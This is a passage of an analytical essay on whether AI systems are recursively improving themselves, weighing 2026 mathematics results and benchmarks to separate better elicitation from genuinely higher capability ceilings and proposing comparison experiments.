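A boundary around only a model's weights excludes nearly everything that matters. A boundary around a whole laboratory includes the researchers, the agents and the experiments. METR measured this larger system, and Burtsev's model uses the same boundary, so people can remain inside it. The important quantity is the share of AI's contributions that survives review, testing and training and ends up in the next model. A laboratory whose staff quickly check and adopt good ideas from its agents may lose a smaller share than a fully automatic one that produces work nobody can trust.

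But a laboratory buys its chips and electricity from other companies and learns from its competitors. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none of them would alone. For example, if each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.7 for how much its improvements help itself and 0.5 for how much they help the other, any improvement would fade if the laboratories worked separately. But when they learn from each other, an improvement that both make adds 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times as much in the next cycle, so it grows. Looking for self-improvement inside one company could therefore miss it. Anthropic justified its redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers, and in this model they would also weaken the loop between laboratories.

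Salvaggio doubts that any of this is recursion. METR relied largely on benchmarks whose answers a computer can check, and developers use reinforcement learning to train models for that kind of task. Salvaggio argues that getting better at such tasks doesn't show that models are getting better at the other things that building a successor requires. Models still need an outside source of good signals about what to change. METR partly agrees, since it limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. But the measured acceleration is still relevant, because writing and testing code is a large part of AI research and a computer can check much of it.

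### Lossy improvement, and how soon

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) takes a position between Salvaggio's and Cotra's. Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development. But an explosion needs a closed loop, bigger gains each round, and a process that keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to weaken all three, as laboratories add more agents and those agents repeat one another's work.

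Lambert argues in part that agents do well when they have a single number to improve, whereas building a leading model means improving many things at once. In the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. A lower error on a test doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Lambert also draws on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

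Lambert wrote this in March 2026, predicting that progress would look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in retrospect. METR's result eight months later fits that prediction less well than a steady pace would have, but does not refute it. If a laboratory moved from one steady pace to another twice as fast, its progress would form a straight line with one bend, while an explosion would require the pace to keep rising.

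The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and the best AI researchers sooner. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In the growth model, raising one exponent from 0.5 to 0.75 more than doubles the time a thousandfold improvement takes, so people who accept the same benchmark figures can make forecasts that differ by years.

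## What evidence would tell the two apart

A new model may beat an old one on a benchmark because it has a higher ceiling, or because it had a bigger budget, better tools or practice on similar questions. Five tests help to separate these explanations.

| Test | If the gain is elicitation | If it is expansion | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the older system the newer one's budget and tools | Most of the gap closes | Most of the gap remains | The older system may also get a hint, such as the news that a problem has a solution |
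| Improve prompts, scaffolds and budgets for both until scores level off | Both level off at about the same score | The newer system levels off higher | Somebody may find a better scaffold later |
| Look for tasks the older system fails at every affordable budget | Apparent cases disappear with more tries | Some cases survive | Too few tries or strict marking can create false cases |
| Try tasks unlike those in the training | Scores rise only where the older system sometimes succeeded | Scores also rise where it practically never did | A real new ability can be narrow, and outsiders rarely know what the training included |
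| Remove outside data, verifiers and human choices one at a time | The gain survives without outside data | The gain shrinks when its source goes | Two sources can replace each other, and computation alone can raise a ceiling |

Suppose that at $1 a question, an older model scores 30% on some test and a newer one scores 50%. At $100 a question they score 48% and 60%, and spending more helps neither. Someone who compared only the $1 scores would credit the new weights with a 20-point gain, even though the older model can gain 18 points through extra spending alone. But the newer model's ceiling is still 12 points higher.

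Removing inputs one at a time shows where a gain came from, but not whether the ceiling rose. AlphaZero still improved without any human games, yet its ceiling rose. The removal test is therefore most useful after another test has found a higher ceiling.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Hardly anyone ran such tests on the AI results that made news in 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list five weaknesses of these results as evidence, four of them from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose what the work cost or how much their own mathematicians guided it. It can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature, and nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

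OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, has most of these weaknesses. It settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by showing that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

The budget was large. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems it tried in that effort. The programmer Simon Willison priced those tokens at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI already sold. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

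The model was also new and, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The best sign that the added capability mattered is a related result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. About 100 agents found it in roughly 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI did not report giving GPT-6 Astra the same 5,000 agent-hours on the Euler problem.

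Several other things changed during the run. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a version of the model that had trained for longer. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to others. The agents could read a saved copy of the internet, and OpenAI asked some groups to look for a breakdown that an outside force helps cause. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out a way to exploit that force.

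The model, the budget and the information all changed together, so the proof can't show which was decisive. It does set a lower bound on the ceiling of the whole system, including OpenAI's staff, with a budget of 130 billion tokens. To find out how much the new weights contributed, OpenAI could give the older model, GPT-6 Astra, the same token budget, Euler solution and prompts. A success would show that the older model was already capable of the proof. A single failure would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how often the newer model would succeed if it started again.

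### Smaller budgets in October

OpenAI's next release makes it hard to credit everything to enormous amounts of computation. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's results on 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI) links that model to the Navier–Stokes announcement. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

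*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates 1 to 20 million tokens per result, so Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so the average leaves out many failures. If each failure took as much compute as a success, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, which is still far less than Navier–Stokes took.

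Lucky searches for counterexamples also can't explain most of the results, because only 21% of them were counterexamples. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

The most striking result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function, which determine how prime numbers are spaced, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie in a strip around the line but had never excluded a band of fixed width. The new proof excludes a quarter of the strip. OpenAI said that it did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean the result needed far more than three hours.

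A model that solves problems with so few resources has a high ceiling even on a small budget. It is unclear whether that ceiling is higher than an older model's, because OpenAI has not reported results for any older model on the same 4,000 problems.

### Half of Astra's problems

In August, a mathematician at a rival company had run something closer to a control experiment by giving an older model the same problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had just announced that an unreleased version of Astra had solved them after they had been stuck for at least ten years. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the rates for Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

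Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five within a day, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People also got both Fable and Sol to solve a sixth through their ordinary chat interfaces. So an existing model could have solved at least six of the ten before Astra's results appeared, but nobody had asked it to.

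One of Fable's five was a problem in quantum computing that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for years. About a month before the announcement, Yuen had tried it on GPT-5.5, which made little progress. Someone might have concluded that models of that period couldn't solve it.

The comparison gave Fable a hint, though, because Alpöge knew that a language model could solve all ten problems. In October OpenAI got a result from only about one problem in eleven, so a list like this could cut the number of attempts someone has to pay for per success from about eleven to perhaps one. The other four problems don't prove Astra's ceiling was higher, since one day is a short time and Alpöge did not have to match OpenAI's budget. Mowshowitz thinks it would have been more responsible for OpenAI to give Sol the same problems and a similar budget before the announcement.

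Elicitation can be as simple as changing the wording of a request. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that Sol proved a conjecture about networks after OpenAI told it not to give up.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

The clearest public comparison uses questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and seemed important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An answer counted only if the model wrote it as a formal proof that a version of the Lean checker accepted.

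GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. A score of two against zero looks like weak evidence, but Epoch AI repeated some of Astra's attempts with larger budgets and various changes to the scaffold:

| Problem | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
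| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, for less than $300. The four older models failed all eight of their combined attempts at these problems. If they had been nearly as reliable as Astra, eight failures would have been very unlikely. This is reasonable evidence that Astra has a higher ceiling at $300 on those two problems.

Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so Astra didn't show it could do them at the benchmark's budget, but it could at about $1,400. The weights didn't change, but someone who saw Astra's score go from two to five without seeing the budgets could easily have thought it was a new model.

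Epoch AI also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at the remaining problems, mostly two to five for each problem. So few attempts could easily miss an ability the model has, because a model that solves a problem half the time will still fail three times in a row one time in eight. Requiring a formal proof may hide more ability. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in May, its argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. In Epoch AI's attempts, a model could have found a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

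The older models should be given more attempts. If one of them failed a problem 59 times in a row, we could be 95% confident that its success rate on that problem was below 5%. At $300 per attempt, this would cost $17,700 per model for each problem. Testing all four models on problems 74 and 126 would cost about $142,000, less than the $220,000 or more that Epoch AI spent on Astra. The published solutions wouldn't invalidate the test as long as the models had no internet access and nobody changed their weights.

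Adamczewski and Bloom also give a small example of removing outside help. Their agent could search a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, create helper agents and keep notes. In an earlier benchmark of open problems, neither the library nor the more elaborate agent had affected accuracy. But the models had probably absorbed much of that literature in training, so the result doesn't show that they could do without the papers.

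### Spanning trees and elliptic curves

Two other results from November 2026 differ in how much came from new ideas and how much from searching with old ones. The first concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of cables that joins a group of towns, given the cost of every possible cable. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding it that uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the number of possible cables. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

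This is good evidence that the model can produce the central ideas of a research paper, because the people who knew the work best said those ideas were not their own. It is poor evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher ceiling than GPT-6 Astra, because comparing their ceilings would require giving the older model the same prompts and budget.

In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2002), Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran described a program and proved that, apart from a constant factor, it was as fast as any program could be that uses no randomness and works by comparing costs. They did not know how fast that was. If the new method also works by comparing costs, as the classic form of the problem requires, then the 2002 program has been running in proportional time all along. Its ceiling has not changed in 24 years, but people have only now learned how high it is.

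The other result concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. A higher rank means that a curve has a richer supply of solutions in fractions. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and the record rose to 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32, using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. As the title of Quanta Magazine's November 2026 report puts it, "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits."

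Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* lists high-rank curves among the open problems for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. A searcher can therefore try huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. More computing power is thus a plausible explanation for the new records, though three steps in four months is very fast after one in 18 years. To test this explanation, researchers could run Elkies's technique with 2026's computing power but no AI. If it also reached 32, the AI would have contributed mainly speed and labour. If it stalled at 29 or 30, the AI systems must have improved the search itself.

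### Three frontiers

People tend to describe all these results as AI "advancing the frontier", which can refer to at least three frontiers. The first is what a single model can do with its weights fixed. The second is what successive models can do, which advances when a laboratory releases a better one. The third is human knowledge, which advances when anybody establishes something new, by any means.

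Human knowledge has clearly advanced. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis that November with internal Claude models. An older study by AI Impacts, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives an idea of the normal rate. It found that about half of notable conjectures are resolved within 100 years. At that rate, we would expect about 0.35 problems out of 100 to be resolved in six months. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns that its data are biased, but these problems could not plausibly account for such a large gap.

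A sudden run of solutions can happen without any model's ceiling rising. A model with fixed weights may solve a famous problem because someone asked it to for the first time. Fable's weights did not need to change for it to solve half of Astra's ten problems. Its ceiling stayed the same, although people learned something new about mathematics and about Fable.

Successive models have also raised the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The index draws on many benchmarks, so a rise is harder to explain by practice on a single type of question. But it doesn't compare models at equal cost, so some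 of the rise may come from models that think for longer.

Even if all of the gain came from better weights, the index would show only that Anthropic had built a model with a higher ceiling. Fable 5.2 did not raise Fable 5.1's ceiling, and neither model worked alone. METR tried to estimate, from inside the company, how much the earlier models contributed.

One of the October proofs, about whether any program can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, comes closer to a system raising its own ceiling because it relies on two other new results from the same release. A model that proves a useful theorem and saves it has less to do on the next problem, so its library of theorems can raise its ceiling, just as the coding agent's saved notes did. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a model found and reused its own results or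 people chose which ones to give it.

Human knowledge can also mean more than a list of proved statements. Sunehag distinguishes a machine's success from an improvement in human understanding, which requires ideas or methods that reduce people's work on related problems. According to Sunehag, Tao argued days before the Navier–Stokes announcement that a solution produced out of public view by an autonomous system with enormous computing power would add almost nothing to mathematics. That seems too pessimistic, at least about published proofs. The day after the announcement, another paper used a language model to inspect OpenAI's Lean code and prove a further result from it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the October papers if they come to understand them.

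Some of those ideas are familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another. Sauer had recently used it in a published paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and cited that paper in solving two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as could be. The model used a human method to reach results that no person had reached. Without Sauer's papers in its training data, it might have found neither proof, or it might have found another way to prove the results.

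### The most informative comparison

None of these results compares a model with itself before and after it did its own improvement work. Researchers could run that comparison now, with any capable model whose weights are public:

1. They save an untouched copy of the model.
2. They give another copy a fixed amount of computation, its training code and a proof checker. It decides what to practise on, how to train and when to stop, and people do not intervene.
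3. Mathematicians then choose new problems that neither copy has seen.
4. Both copies attempt the problems at several budgets, with the same choice of scaffolds. The untouched copy also gets extra attempts worth as much computation as the other copy spent on improving itself.

The last step matters most. If the untouched copy catches up when it has the extra attempts, self-improvement and plain repetition were two ways of using computation to get the same result. If it still fails on some problems that the improved copy solves reliably, the model has raised its own ceiling at every computation budget tested.

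The answer may depend on how many problems people want to solve. Suppose the improvement costs $100,000 and reduces the cost of a reliable solution from $1,000 to $200. It saves $800 per problem, so it pays for itself after 125 problems. Someone with only ten problems would spend less by using the original model.

A third copy, trained with the same amount of computation using a standard recipe written by people, would show whether the model's own choices helped or whether any extra training would have worked as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a fixed editor was a similar comparison, though spending was not equal. Researchers could then repeat the experiment without the proof checker, or with less human-written text. They could also test for recursive gain by letting the improved copy carry out the next round.

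A result from an open model would be less impressive than one from the strongest systems, and a failure might only mean that the model was too weak a researcher to start with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run the same experiment on their own models, with an outside evaluator such as METR choosing the problems after training finished.
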